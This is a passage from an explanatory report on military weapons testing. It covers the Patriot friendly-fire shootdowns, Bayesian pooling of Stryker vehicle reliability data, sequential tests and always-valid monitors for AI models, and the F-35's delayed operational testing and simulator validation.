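The Defense Science Board partly blamed a mismatch between Patriot's operating rules and the conditions of the war. Crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

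The same weapon can look very safe or very dangerous depending on what its errors are divided by. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so 18 percent of them were against friendly aircraft. When real targets are rare, even a tiny chance of misclassifying each friendly aircraft can produce a large share of wrong shots.

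Such a small chance is also nearly impossible to measure in a designed test. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a mistake. Only simulation or long use can supply that many trials, and data from use have their own biases. A more practical test would show crews screens full of friendly aircraft, with an occasional false missile among them, and record what they do.

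### Warnings before the war

IFF's failure should not have surprised the Army. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown the weakness. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), one reason for the poor results was that queries from too many stations had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises. Philip Coyle, a former head of DOT&E, told the magazine that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems when air-defense systems tried to tell friend from foe.

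*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had also revealed the classification problem, in which the software confused one kind of target with another. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and crews' training and tactics did not reflect the findings. Testers assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but never checked whether they could.

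There were more warnings in the weeks before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is the account of a television reporter who was living with the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18. He saw missile tracks appear on its screens when there were no missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the contractor, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An officer reported the false tracks daily, but Raytheon's trainer at the site could not reproduce them. A Patriot unit in Jordan had similar problems months earlier. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper, confirms that Patriot sites did not share what they knew about such anomalies.

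According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working when the F/A-18 was shot down. Soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the data were often too limited to establish exactly what had gone wrong in the friendly-fire incidents. Published accounts of the F/A-18 case still differ. CNA says that Patriot mistook the aircraft itself for a ballistic missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it searched for its target. The remedy would be better classification rules in the first case and a way to reject interference in the second. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) notes that US Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the shootdown.

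### Where the chain broke

| Step | 1991: clock error | 2003: identification and false tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Israeli units recorded data; US units did not | Exercises and tests produced records, but one battalion's combat recorders were broken |
| Notice | The project office saw the shift in the Israeli data | Testers and crews saw the problems, but Patriot sites did not compare notes |
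| Diagnose | The office found the error but did not calculate the safe running time | Mode 4's weakness was familiar; the false tracks remained unexplained |
| Fix | Corrected software was ready in five days | Mode 4 had no robust fix |
| Deliver | The software arrived a day late, after a vague warning | Test findings did not reach crews' training |

The decisive failure in 1991 was in delivering the fix, while in 2003 it was in fixing an identification weakness that people had known about for years. Ownership may explain part of the difference. The Patriot project office was solely responsible for the clock, whereas IFF depends on equipment in Army batteries and in the aircraft of other services and allies. The Defense Science Board described identification and the shared picture of the airspace as problems that went beyond Patriot. A project manager could not have solved them alone, whatever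 the exercises showed.

Commanders could still restrict the weapon's use, which is different from having the legal authority to order a technical fix. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected aircraft immediately, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request permission. By his account, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that Iraq had no more missiles to fire at the defended areas.

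The Army later wrote new software to correct many of the problems. Hawley's team took part in its operational test and found that errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. The request to release the software mostly omitted the problems with crews' performance and training. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He had an earlier position to defend, having warned about automatic operation in 1992, but the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control.

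### Limits of the comparison with learned models

Patriot's clock error followed a formula, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to predict when it would become dangerous. GAO's auditors could examine the machine instructions and check the correction by repeating the key calculations. Engineers can't check a trained model this way, and every retrained version needs new tests. The 1991 fix took five days to prepare and ten to deliver, but that timetable is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an army could safely replace a target-recognition model.

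The Tornado case is a closer parallel, because the aircraft fitted the software's description of a missile. Even so, the British investigators could identify that the criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq and recommend narrower ones. A trained model has no written list of criteria to narrow. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that military AI may introduce new types of error, and CNA expects traditional testing to be unsuitable for autonomous systems that change over time. The Patriot cases cannot show what drift in a learned model would look like in field records, or how much evidence would justify retraining it.

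The two shootdowns provide unusually clear ground truth, because the wreckage and dead aircrew left no doubt that Patriot had fired at the wrong targets. But two examples would be far too few for retraining a model. The false missile tracks would have been more useful. Riggs reported hundreds of them, and engineers could have compared each one with the known positions of friendly aircraft if somebody had saved the data.

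## Stryker vehicles: combining test evidence with statistics

The Stryker is a family of wheeled armored vehicles that the US Army tested in 2003. The operational test lasted two weeks, which was too short to show how reliable some of the vehicles were, but the Army had already driven most of them much farther in developmental tests. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues (2015) worked out what the Army could have learned by analyzing both sets of results together. Their methods could also use records from exercises and combat, as a continuum of testing would require, if units save the data. It is hard to decide how much an older or less realistic result should count.

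### Eight vehicles and two sets of tests

The Stryker family has ten versions, and the study covers eight. The basic version carries infantry, and the others carry different equipment on the same chassis, such as antitank missiles, a mortar or medical gear. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that force a vehicle out of service immediately or prevent it from entering service.

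In developmental testing, the Stryker vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In operational testing, they drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles. The roads, drivers and mission lengths differed between the two. According to Dickinson and colleagues, reliability typically falls by 20 to 50 percent when a vehicle program moves to operational testing.

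The Pentagon's standard analysis used only the operational results and treated each version of the vehicle separately. It assumed an exponential distribution, in which a vehicle is equally likely to break down on every mile, so the estimated average distance between aborts is total miles divided by the number of aborts. This works reasonably well for the infantry carrier, which had 35 aborts. It works less well for the commander's vehicle, which had only one abort in 8,494 miles. That gave an estimate of 8,494 miles, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1,525 to 335,495. No single commander's vehicle drove more than about 2,000 miles in the test, and the developmental results suggested an average of about 2,200 miles between aborts.

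The medical evacuation vehicle had no aborts in 1,967 miles, so analysts can't estimate its average distance between aborts by dividing miles by aborts, but they can set a lower limit on it. If a vehicle averages m miles between aborts, its chance of driving T miles without one is e^(−T/m), which drops to 5 percent when T is about three times m. Analysts can therefore be 95 percent confident that the vehicle averages at least 657 miles between aborts.

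Statisticians call the version for counted trials the "rule of three". If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The limits given earlier for the reconnaissance drone's target-recognition model come from this rule. The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no best estimate. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, notes that many modern systems do not fail during testing, which is one reason engineers turn to methods that can use other information.

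### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian analysis combines earlier knowledge with new data in three parts. The prior is a probability distribution that describes what testers believe about a quantity before they see the new data. The likelihood measures how probable the new data would be for each possible value of that quantity. The posterior is the updated belief:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

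Suppose the drone finds its target in 46 of 50 developmental trials and then in 16 of 20 operational trials. The Army requires a success rate of at least 0.80. The testers start with a flat prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the prior is Beta(a,b) and the drone has s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(a+s, b+f), with mean (a+s)/(a+b+s+f). *Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022) explains that a and b act like successes and failures the testers have already seen.

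After the developmental trials, the testers' distribution is Beta(47,5). They use this as the prior for the operational trials, which update it to Beta(63,9), with a mean of 63/72, or 0.875. But this calculation gives a trial on a test range, with vehicles parked in known positions, the same weight as a trial against a mock enemy who hides the vehicles.

The testers can instead discount the developmental data or ignore them altogether. If each developmental trial counts as one fifth of an operational one, the 46 successes and 4 failures become 9.2 and 0.8.

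| Weight of a developmental trial | Posterior | Mean success rate | Probability that the rate is at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Beta(63, 9) | 0.875 | 0.96 |
| One fifth | Beta(26.2, 5.8) | 0.819 | 0.64 |
| Zero | Beta(17, 5) | 0.773 | 0.41 |

The same drone performance can pass or fail depending on the weight used and how sure officials want to be that the drone meets the requirement. If they want to be 90 percent sure, it passes only with full weight. With half weight the probability is 0.84, enough for an 80 percent standard. If they accept anything better than even odds, it passes even with one-fifth weight.

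The results alone don't determine the weight. The drone failed eight times in all. If it were equally good in both settings, four or more of those failures would fall in the operational trials by chance about 16 percent of the time. The gap between 92 and 80 percent might be due to luck or to the hiding enemy. Somebody has to judge how similar the two kinds of trial were, and a program manager and an operational tester may disagree.

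### How pooling changed the Stryker estimates

Dickinson and colleagues used a hierarchical model instead of choosing a weight by hand. The model gives each vehicle its own reliability but assumes that all eight reliabilities come from a common distribution, whose center and spread are determined by the data. If the vehicles have similar reliability, the model pulls the estimate for a little-tested vehicle strongly toward the others. If they differ widely, it pulls less. The estimate for a vehicle with plenty of data moves little in either case. The Institute for Defense Analyses (2013), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon and employed two of the study's authors, described such models as letting the data set the weights.

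The model also links the two kinds of test by multiplying every vehicle's developmental reliability by the same factor to give its operational reliability. The estimate of this factor was 0.83, a 17 percent loss of reliability. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.53 to 1.26, so the vehicles might have been more reliable in operational testing, but the model gave an 83 percent probability that they were not.

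The study also replaced the exponential distribution with a Weibull distribution, which lets the risk of a breakdown rise or fall with the distance since the last one. This model was fitted using both Bayesian and frequentist methods. The frequentist analysis used only the test data, and its methods are judged by how often they would go wrong over many repetitions. The two gave broadly similar results. The table compares the standard analysis with the Bayesian one, in miles between aborts, with 95 percent intervals.

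| Vehicle | Operational aborts | Operational data alone | Pooled Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Antitank missile | 12 | 861 (493 to 1,667) | 1,541 (870 to 2,649) |
| Mortar | 4 | 1,130 (441 to 4,148) | 1,175 (504 to 2,412) |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2,687 (743 to 22,187) | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) |
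| Commander's | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Fire support | 1 | 2,306 (414 to 91,082) | 2,114 (994 to 4,247) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | none (at least 657) | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

The gains are clearest in the bottom half of the table. The estimate for the commander's vehicle drops from an implausible 8,494 miles to 2,664, and its interval narrows to a range that an Army planner could use. The medical vehicle gets an estimate for the first time, but it is based almost entirely on data from the other seven vehicles. The medical vehicle has no developmental data, so its interval is wide.

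The infantry carrier is more troubling, because its estimate rises from below the requirement to above it. Pooling explains only a small part of that rise. With the exponential distribution and a single shift between the tests, the published totals give an estimate of about 930 miles, still short of 1,000. The Weibull distribution accounts for most of the rest, and the frequentist Weibull estimate is 1,149 miles. In the fitted model, a vehicle that has already gone a long way without an abort becomes less likely to have one on the next mile. The operational test cut many runs short, and in the model some of them would have gone on for a very long time. The 95 percent interval includes 1,000 miles in every version, so none shows firmly whether the infantry carrier met its requirement.

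The single shift is also questionable because it gives the infantry, engineer and antitank vehicles the same 17 percent loss as the rest. These three had 60 of the 68 operational aborts, and by simple division each averaged only 40 to 54 percent of its distance between aborts in developmental testing. The difference matters a good deal for the engineer vehicle, because its operational results alone put it clearly below 1,000 miles, while the pooled interval extends just above that figure.

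Dickinson and colleagues concluded that their estimates were more accurate as well as more precise. This is easy to believe for the commander's vehicle. But they did not compare any of the estimates with the Strykers' later record in service, which would have been the best check.

The analysts also had to correct the data, which better record-keeping would have made unnecessary. Nine aborts were recorded at zero miles because mechanics had found a second fault while fixing the first. The second fault must have developed earlier, so the analysts estimated where and divided the distance between the two faults.

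Other statisticians have since treated the Stryker data as a standard test case. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (2023), a report on university research for DOT&E, compares three ways of combining the two tests. A hierarchical model fits all the data at once, so analysts have to refit it whenever new data arrive. A fixed discount, like the one fifth in the drone example, is easy to update, but someone has to choose its value. A normalized power prior estimates the discount from the data along with the other unknowns, but takes much more computing. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (2025), Krometis, Provost and colleagues measured how each assumption affected the Stryker results and stressed that analysts must be able to justify their assumptions.

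### When the old evidence no longer fits

Pooling test data made sense for the Stryker because the vehicles shared a chassis and the Army made no major changes between late developmental testing and the operational test. Two versions of a target-recognition model may share their design and most of their training images, but 50 successes by the old version are weak evidence that the retrained one still recognizes a particular tank. A hierarchical model could in principle estimate how much versions usually differ, but only after testers had measured several of them. With only one old version and one new one, the analyst has to guess how much to discount the old results.

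A new theater causes a similar problem even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the drone found its target 960 times in 1,000 desert exercises, but only 12 times in its first 20 trials in snow. Pooling all the trials with a flat prior gives a mean success rate of 0.95 and near certainty that the drone meets the 0.80 requirement. The snow trials alone give a mean of 0.59. A large amount of operational data, which should be the main advantage of a continuum, can therefore hide the change that evaluators need to see.

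DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, an undated guidance note, tells testers to weight old data by its relevance and to avoid any prior so strong that they would learn almost nothing from the operational test. *A Framework for Using Priors in a Continuum of Testing* (Sieck and Krometis, 2024) considers how priors should change from one test phase to the next, including when engineers have modified the system in between.

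Theimer recommends a check that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980. The prior implies a probability for each possible test result. After the test, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of the actual result and every result that was no more likely. If the total is below 0.05, the prior probably does not describe the system.

In Theimer's own example, a system must succeed more than 90 percent of the time, and its testers start from a Beta(99,1) prior, as if they had already seen 99 successes and one failure. The system then succeeds in only 85 percent of 80 trials. The posterior still gives a probability above 0.9 that the system meets the requirement, but Box's check rejects the prior.

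The check would also flag the desert data immediately. It helps much less with the original drone example, where the fully weighted prior, Beta(47,5), scores about 0.15 against 16 successes in 20. The check therefore does not flag full pooling, even though the choice of weight decides whether the drone passes. Small operational tests can reveal a badly wrong prior but will often miss one that is only somewhat too optimistic.

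### Wald's sequential test

The analyses so far begin once the test is over. A sequential test lets evaluators look at the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised the best-known one in 1943, while working in a Columbia University group of statisticians that studied military problems. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group's research, later recalled that the idea began with Captain Garret Schuyler, a Navy ordnance officer who objected to how many rounds a conventional test required. Schuyler thought an experienced officer at the proving ground would often see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was plainly better or worse. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman took the problem to Wald, whose solution stayed secret until 1945.

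Wald's test compares two possible failure rates. Suppose the Army would be happy with a drone that fails in 10 percent of trials but not with one that fails in 20 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. After each trial the evaluator calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at 20 percent than at 10 percent:

likelihood ratio = (0.20/0.10)^failures × (0.80/0.90)^successes

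A failure doubles the ratio, and a success multiplies it by 8/9. The evaluator accepts the higher failure rate if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), accepts the lower one if it falls to 1/19, and keeps testing while it is between those limits.

If the drone never fails, the ratio after 24 trials is 0.0592, still above the limit of 1/19 (0.0526). The 25th success takes it just below the limit, and the evaluator accepts the lower rate. One failure cancels nearly six successes, so a drone that fails once needs 31 successes in total. If the drone fails its first five trials, the evaluator accepts the higher rate.

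Most tests take longer than 25 trials. A drone with a true failure rate of 10 percent would get through 25 trials without a failure only about 7 percent of the time. On average the test needs roughly 72 trials if the true rate is 10 percent and 60 if it is 20 percent, while a test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 133. The difference is smaller when the true rate lies in between. At around 14.5 percent the average is about 106 trials, and individual tests can run much longer.

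Accepting the lower rate shows that a failure rate of 10 percent fits the results far better than 20 percent does, but not that the drone fails in fewer than 10 percent of trials. By the rule of three, even 25 trials without a failure, in a test of fixed size, would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 12 percent.

The same idea works with Bayesian estimates. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's team used the Stryker data to calculate how many test miles the Army could have avoided on each version by stopping once the answer was clear enough. Sieck, a statistician at the Air Force Institute of Technology, showed in simulations that a suitable discounted prior can let testers stop even earlier.

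### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Wald set his limits for a check after every trial, whereas an ordinary test of fixed size allows for only one check, at the end. If the drone is performing exactly as it should, such a test has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. Every extra check gives an unlucky streak another chance to trigger one. In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect for data that accumulate in equal batches. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14 percent with 5 checks, 19 percent with 10, and 25 percent with 20. If the checks never stop, a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

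The problem is worse when evaluators judge each batch separately. A unit that tests each month's data at the 5 percent significance level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12). Checking the results repeatedly can also let a bad system pass if its supporters stop the test the first time the results look good.

An always-valid interval solves this by staying correct however often people look and whenever they decide to stop. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a particular error rate, say 5 percent. If the true rate is 5 percent, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator rules out that error rate.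 With one such gambler for each possible rate, the interval consists of the rates not yet ruled out.

Suppose the gambler spreads the bet evenly over every other possible rate, and the drone then makes no errors in n trials. The dollar that was bet against an error rate p has become

1 / [(n + 1) × (1 − p)^n]

After 60 trials, this reaches 20 only for error rates of 11 percent or more, whereas the limit from a single look at the end would be 5 percent. After 300 trials, the limits are about 2.9 percent with repeated looks and 1 percent with a single look. Statisticians have found tighter versions, but all of them give up some precision in return for the freedom to look at any time. That trade is probably worthwhile for a fielded system that somebody will watch for years.

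Bayesian testers can also raise their long-run error rate by checking results repeatedly, even though the posterior stays mathematically consistent with its prior. Suppose testers start from a flat prior and pass the drone as soon as they are 90 percent sure that it meets the 0.80 requirement. Ten straight successes are then enough. A drone with a true success rate of 75 percent will pass this way in about 6 percent of tests, and if it doesn't pass after the first ten trials, it can still pass later.

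### Arguments over Bayesian testing

*Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (Sieck and Kolsti, 2023), published in the same journal issue as the continuum proposal, is the fullest defense of these methods for officials who are not statisticians. It gives three reasons to use them. First, small tests yield more precise estimates when analysts can add relevant earlier knowledge. Second, the results give decision-makers the probability they want. A Bayesian can report a 92 percent chance that a mortar exceeds its required range, whereas a frequentist reports how surprising the data would be if it did not, which people easily misread. Third, analysts can update their estimates after each result, so a program can stop testing when it has enough information.

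It is unclear how much the plainer wording helps. In a small pilot, researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center asked people who were not AI experts to choose between image classifiers. Participants made better choices with one chart of the classifiers' mistakes than with another, even though both charts came with the same numbers and participants said they had relied on the numbers. The researchers took this as a sign that people overestimate how well they understand statistics.

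The oldest objection is that testers can choose a prior that makes the system pass. Sieck and Kolsti's main remedy is for everyone on the test team to agree on the prior in writing before seeing any results. They also advise running the analysis at least twice, once with an informative prior and once with an uninformative one. If the analyses lead to different decisions, the program has not collected enough data. By that standard, the drone in the worked example needs more operational trials, whatever weight its manager prefers.

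This remedy depends on somebody enforcing it, as the FDA, the US drug regulator, does in medicine. Its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), issued in January, asks companies to justify their prior and their success criteria before a trial begins, and to show, usually by simulation, how often the planned trial would reach the right conclusion. DOT&E's note also required the test plan to name the prior and its sources, but it left the size of any discount to judgment. The guidebook series that included the note ended in December 2024, when the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) replaced the last edition.

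A second objection is that the simple formulas treat every trial as independent. If the drone's 20 operational trials came from five flights with four target vehicles each, fog on one flight would spoil all four of its results. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 20 trials provide only as much information as 8 independent ones. Data from use are often far more repetitive. For example, a thousand video frames of one parked truck contain little more information than a single frame.

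One response is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the data. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to test results that may depend on one another. The method guards against false optimism, but a program may need more testing than it can afford to offset the pessimism.

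There is also no agreed standard for this kind of analysis. When DOT&E reported on the Stryker to Congress, it used 80 percent confidence limits, while Dickinson and colleagues used 95 percent. An article in the ITEA Journal (2025) compared five ways to test the reliability of new information systems because it found no comprehensive guidance on which to use. The definition of a failure can also vary between tests. Wojton and colleagues describe a competition to build the Army's Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, in which only one of three companies met its reliability goal by the operational test. That company had scored its own earlier tests using the operational testers' failure definitions, so it knew which faults to fix.

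Pooling has been slow to spread as a result. In 2004, a National Academies panel recommended that the Army combine its Stryker tests with data from training and from use in the field. Fifteen years later, Wojton and colleagues found good individual examples but no common practice. They also suggested that fleet records, such as repair rates, can be better than a follow-on test for judging whether an upgrade has worked. In Britain, the defense company QinetiQ was already routinely using a hierarchical Bayesian system to assess the reliability of military vehicles from design through operational use, according to a *Comment* (2007) in a statistics journal.

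### Uses on AI systems

Some of the most developed applications of these statistical methods to AI involve self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied what amounts to the rule of three to road deaths. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe. Statisticians have since used conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much earlier evidence of safety could reduce such distances. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues this work. The calculations assume that the software stays the same during those miles, but manufacturers update it often.

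Sequential methods suit AI systems better in this respect, because they can give an answer before the next update. In 2025 David Snyder and colleagues used a sequential test to compare policies for controlling robots. The experimenters could check the results after each trial and stop once one policy was clearly better, without raising the risk of a false conclusion.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas (2022) applied always-valid intervals to models already in use. Their monitor estimates a model's error rate during testing and again after deployment, updating the later estimate as the model is used. It raises an alarm only when the error rate in use exceeds the rate in testing by more than a chosen margin. Harmless drift, such as a change in the images that does not cause more errors, does not set it off. But the monitor needs correct labels for at least some of the model's outputs,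 and a unit using a targeting system often has none.

Military use of these methods on AI is less developed. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's project also covered AI systems, but its Bayesian team relied mainly on the Stryker. The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems recommends testing continuously and quantifying risk. Before using an always-valid monitor on a fielded drone, the Pentagon would also have to set the margin that triggers the alarm.

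## The F-35: testing an aircraft already in service and still changing

The Stryker study combined results from two finished sets of tests, but testers of the F-35 fighter have to keep producing results for an aircraft that is already in service and still changing. Lockheed Martin builds this stealth aircraft in three versions: the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B, which can land vertically, for the Marine Corps, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. Its software combines readings from several sensors into one picture of nearby threats. Pilots depend on that picture much as a drone operator depends on a target-recognition model, though few people would call the F-35 an AI system.

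### What a follow-on test can compel

Follow-on operational testing begins after the initial operational test. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the services' operational test agencies run it and must write a plan and a report for each event. They may test after a modification, in response to a new threat, or to verify that engineers have corrected earlier faults. Programs that use the Pentagon's acquisition pathways for urgent needs, rapid prototyping or rapid fielding are generally exempt.

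The initial test has more legal force than a follow-on test because Congress required it before full-rate production. No general law similarly requires a follow-on test before an upgrade. DOT&E approves the most important follow-on tests of programs it oversees, and it can withhold approval if the system or the test equipment is not ready. Before full-rate production, a refusal can delay the production decision, but afterward it may delay only the test while units keep using the system.

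Congress also requires a report when the Pentagon decides to put a major system into operational use before the full-rate decision. DOT&E must send this early fielding report to the Secretary of Defense and the defense committees as soon as practicable. The report must address the same questions as the final report, but the law does not require the Pentagon to wait for it before using the system. It serves as a warning, and its effect depends on whether the Secretary or Congress acts on it.

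Testers can support an early fielding decision with an operational assessment, a smaller test that may use pre-production equipment. The assessment covers the theater where troops will use the system.

### Ready in 2015, approved in 2024

The F-35 spent almost nine years in service before the Pentagon made its full-rate decision:

- July 2015: the Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat. The Air Force followed in August 2016 and the Navy in February 2019.
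- January 2018: the initial operational test began with a cold-weather deployment to Alaska.
- December 2018: pilots began the main combat missions on open-air ranges. They flew the last of these in July 2020.
- September 2023: pilots completed the final trials in a simulator.
- February 2024: DOT&E sent its report to the Pentagon and Congress.
- March 2024: the Pentagon approved full-rate production.

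According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2024, the US services had received 649 aircraft by July 2024, not counting those used only for developmental testing. Nearly all of these must have arrived before the March decision, because the services had accepted almost no new aircraft for a year. Allied air forces had received others.

Lockheed Martin had by then been producing F-35s for nearly thirteen years, in fifteen annual lots. Legally, this was still low-rate initial production, which is meant to limit the damage if a test goes badly. The Pentagon followed the rule that the test must come before full-rate production, but the rule no longer offered much protection against a bad result.

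Building aircraft during development also made the test harder. The initial test team's 23 American, British and Dutch aircraft came from production lots 3 to 9 (DOT&E, 2024). Mechanics had to bring all of them up to the lot 9 standard before formal testing could start.

DOT&E judged the test adequate, but the public version of its report blacks out most of the combat results. The readable parts describe a gun that could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation, and units on test deployments that took fewer aircraft and flew fewer missions than planned. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead* noted that the Pentagon approved full-rate production only a month after the report. With hundreds of aircraft already in service, the Pentagon probably would not have stopped production altogether, whatever the report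 found.

### Why real flights were not enough

The open-air part of the initial test consisted of 89 mission trials and 75 events in which pilots released real weapons. The mission trials took place mostly over ranges in Nevada and California, with American fighters playing the enemy. Pilots cannot fire real missiles at each other, so instruments on each aircraft reported its position to the range's computers. When a pilot "fired", a computer calculated the missile's path and the chance of a hit, and controllers removed from the trial any aircraft it scored as destroyed.

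This let a commander's plan succeed or fail in near real time, but it also introduced errors. An F-35 normally warns its pilot when its sensors detect an incoming missile. No real missile was in the air, so another computer model generated the warnings. It could produce a radar warning even when the pilot had switched the radar to standby. DOT&E concluded that the simulated warnings were very probably much better than real ones and sometimes gave the F-35 an advantage in fights. Nobody could measure this bias, because that would have meant firing live missiles at a piloted aircraft.

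The trials also fell short of the plan. The plan called for some enemy formations with stealth aircraft in missions to defend an area against enemy fighters, but only one valid open-air trial included any. The test team cut the number of valid defensive trials from 16 to 10, partly because too few F-35s were fit to fly. On combined missions, in which one group of F-35s fought off defenses while another bombed a target, 13 of the 20 valid trials lacked the planned formations of four identical aircraft.

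Ground truth was sometimes missing even in these designed events. When F-35s searched for warships, the Navy did not tell the testers where the ships actually were or which of the ships' radars were on. Without that information, analysts could not fully check the F-35's reports or diagnose why it had performed poorly.

A planned comparison with older fighters shrank from 18 trials to two because of cost, schedule and the demands on other units. The two trials did not produce enough usable data for a comparison.

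### Validating the simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, was supposed to fill these gaps. Pilots sit in replica F-35 cockpits inside domes that show the view outside. Other pilots fly the enemy aircraft, and computers simulate the missiles, ground defenses and supporting forces. The simulator can present many modern threats at once, which no American range could do.

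The simulator had to go through verification, validation and accreditation before its results could count. Verification checks that programmers have built the model they intended. Validation checks that the model behaves like the real thing. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the model for a particular use.

Validating the simulator is difficult because there are so few real missions to compare it with. Suppose it predicts that F-35s will succeed in 80 percent of missions, and they succeed in 16 of 20 real ones. At 95 percent confidence, those 20 results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, so comparing whole missions can expose only a badly wrong simulator.

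Evaluators therefore compare narrower measurements, such as the distance at which a radar detects a given aircraft. One flight can supply many of these, though they are not fully independent. DOT&E wrote that the simulator's models had to match the performance of systems and subsystems in the open-air trials and in developmental testing, and that the simulator trials would not have been credible without those data. But even if every part of a model is accurate, errors can appear in how the parts interact.

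The simulator's validation report is dated September 7, 2023, more than three years after the last open-air mission. DOT&E approved the scored trials the next day, and the pilots finished them that month. The 64 trials consisted of 31 combined attack missions, 11 defensive missions against piloted aircraft and 22 against cruise missiles. In August, DOT&E had also agreed to let practice runs count if the validation later supported them.

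DOT&E considered the simulator's results for the main missions more credible than those from the ranges, mainly because the simulated enemy was more realistic. It also cautioned that the simulator could not predict in detail how a radar or jammer would perform once installed in an aircraft, and that the simulated F-35s never broke down as real ones do. Because evaluators had validated the simulator only for a fairly narrow set of threats and conditions, its results could not support conclusions about more advanced enemies.

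The simulator also ran old software, the version the F-35 had used when formal testing began in December 2018, although the program had since released later versions to squadrons. DOT&E accepted this because the updates had added very little capability. If the upgrades had arrived on schedule, the validated model might have represented an aircraft that squadrons no longer flew.

The same problem has returned with the next version. In its fiscal 2024 chapter, DOT&E reported a plan to accredit an updated F-35 model in fiscal 2026, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) gives the date as fiscal 2027. This model represents aircraft with the older set of onboard computers, while the factory now builds F-35s with a new set.

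The 2023 continuum proposal relied on digital twins for systems in service. Digital twins come under the same Department of Defense rules as other simulations, so evaluators cannot accredit one until they have verified and validated it. Data from real aircraft do not validate a twin's predictions for software that no aircraft has flown, so someone has to repeat at least part of the comparison between the twin and real aircraft after each significant change.

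### New software every six months

The F-35's main development phase ended in April 2018, and the program planned to deliver a small software increment to squadrons every six months. Each increment would add capabilities and fix faults. The program expected to rely more on simulation and less on test flights. As written, the plan was close to what advocates of continuous testing recommend.

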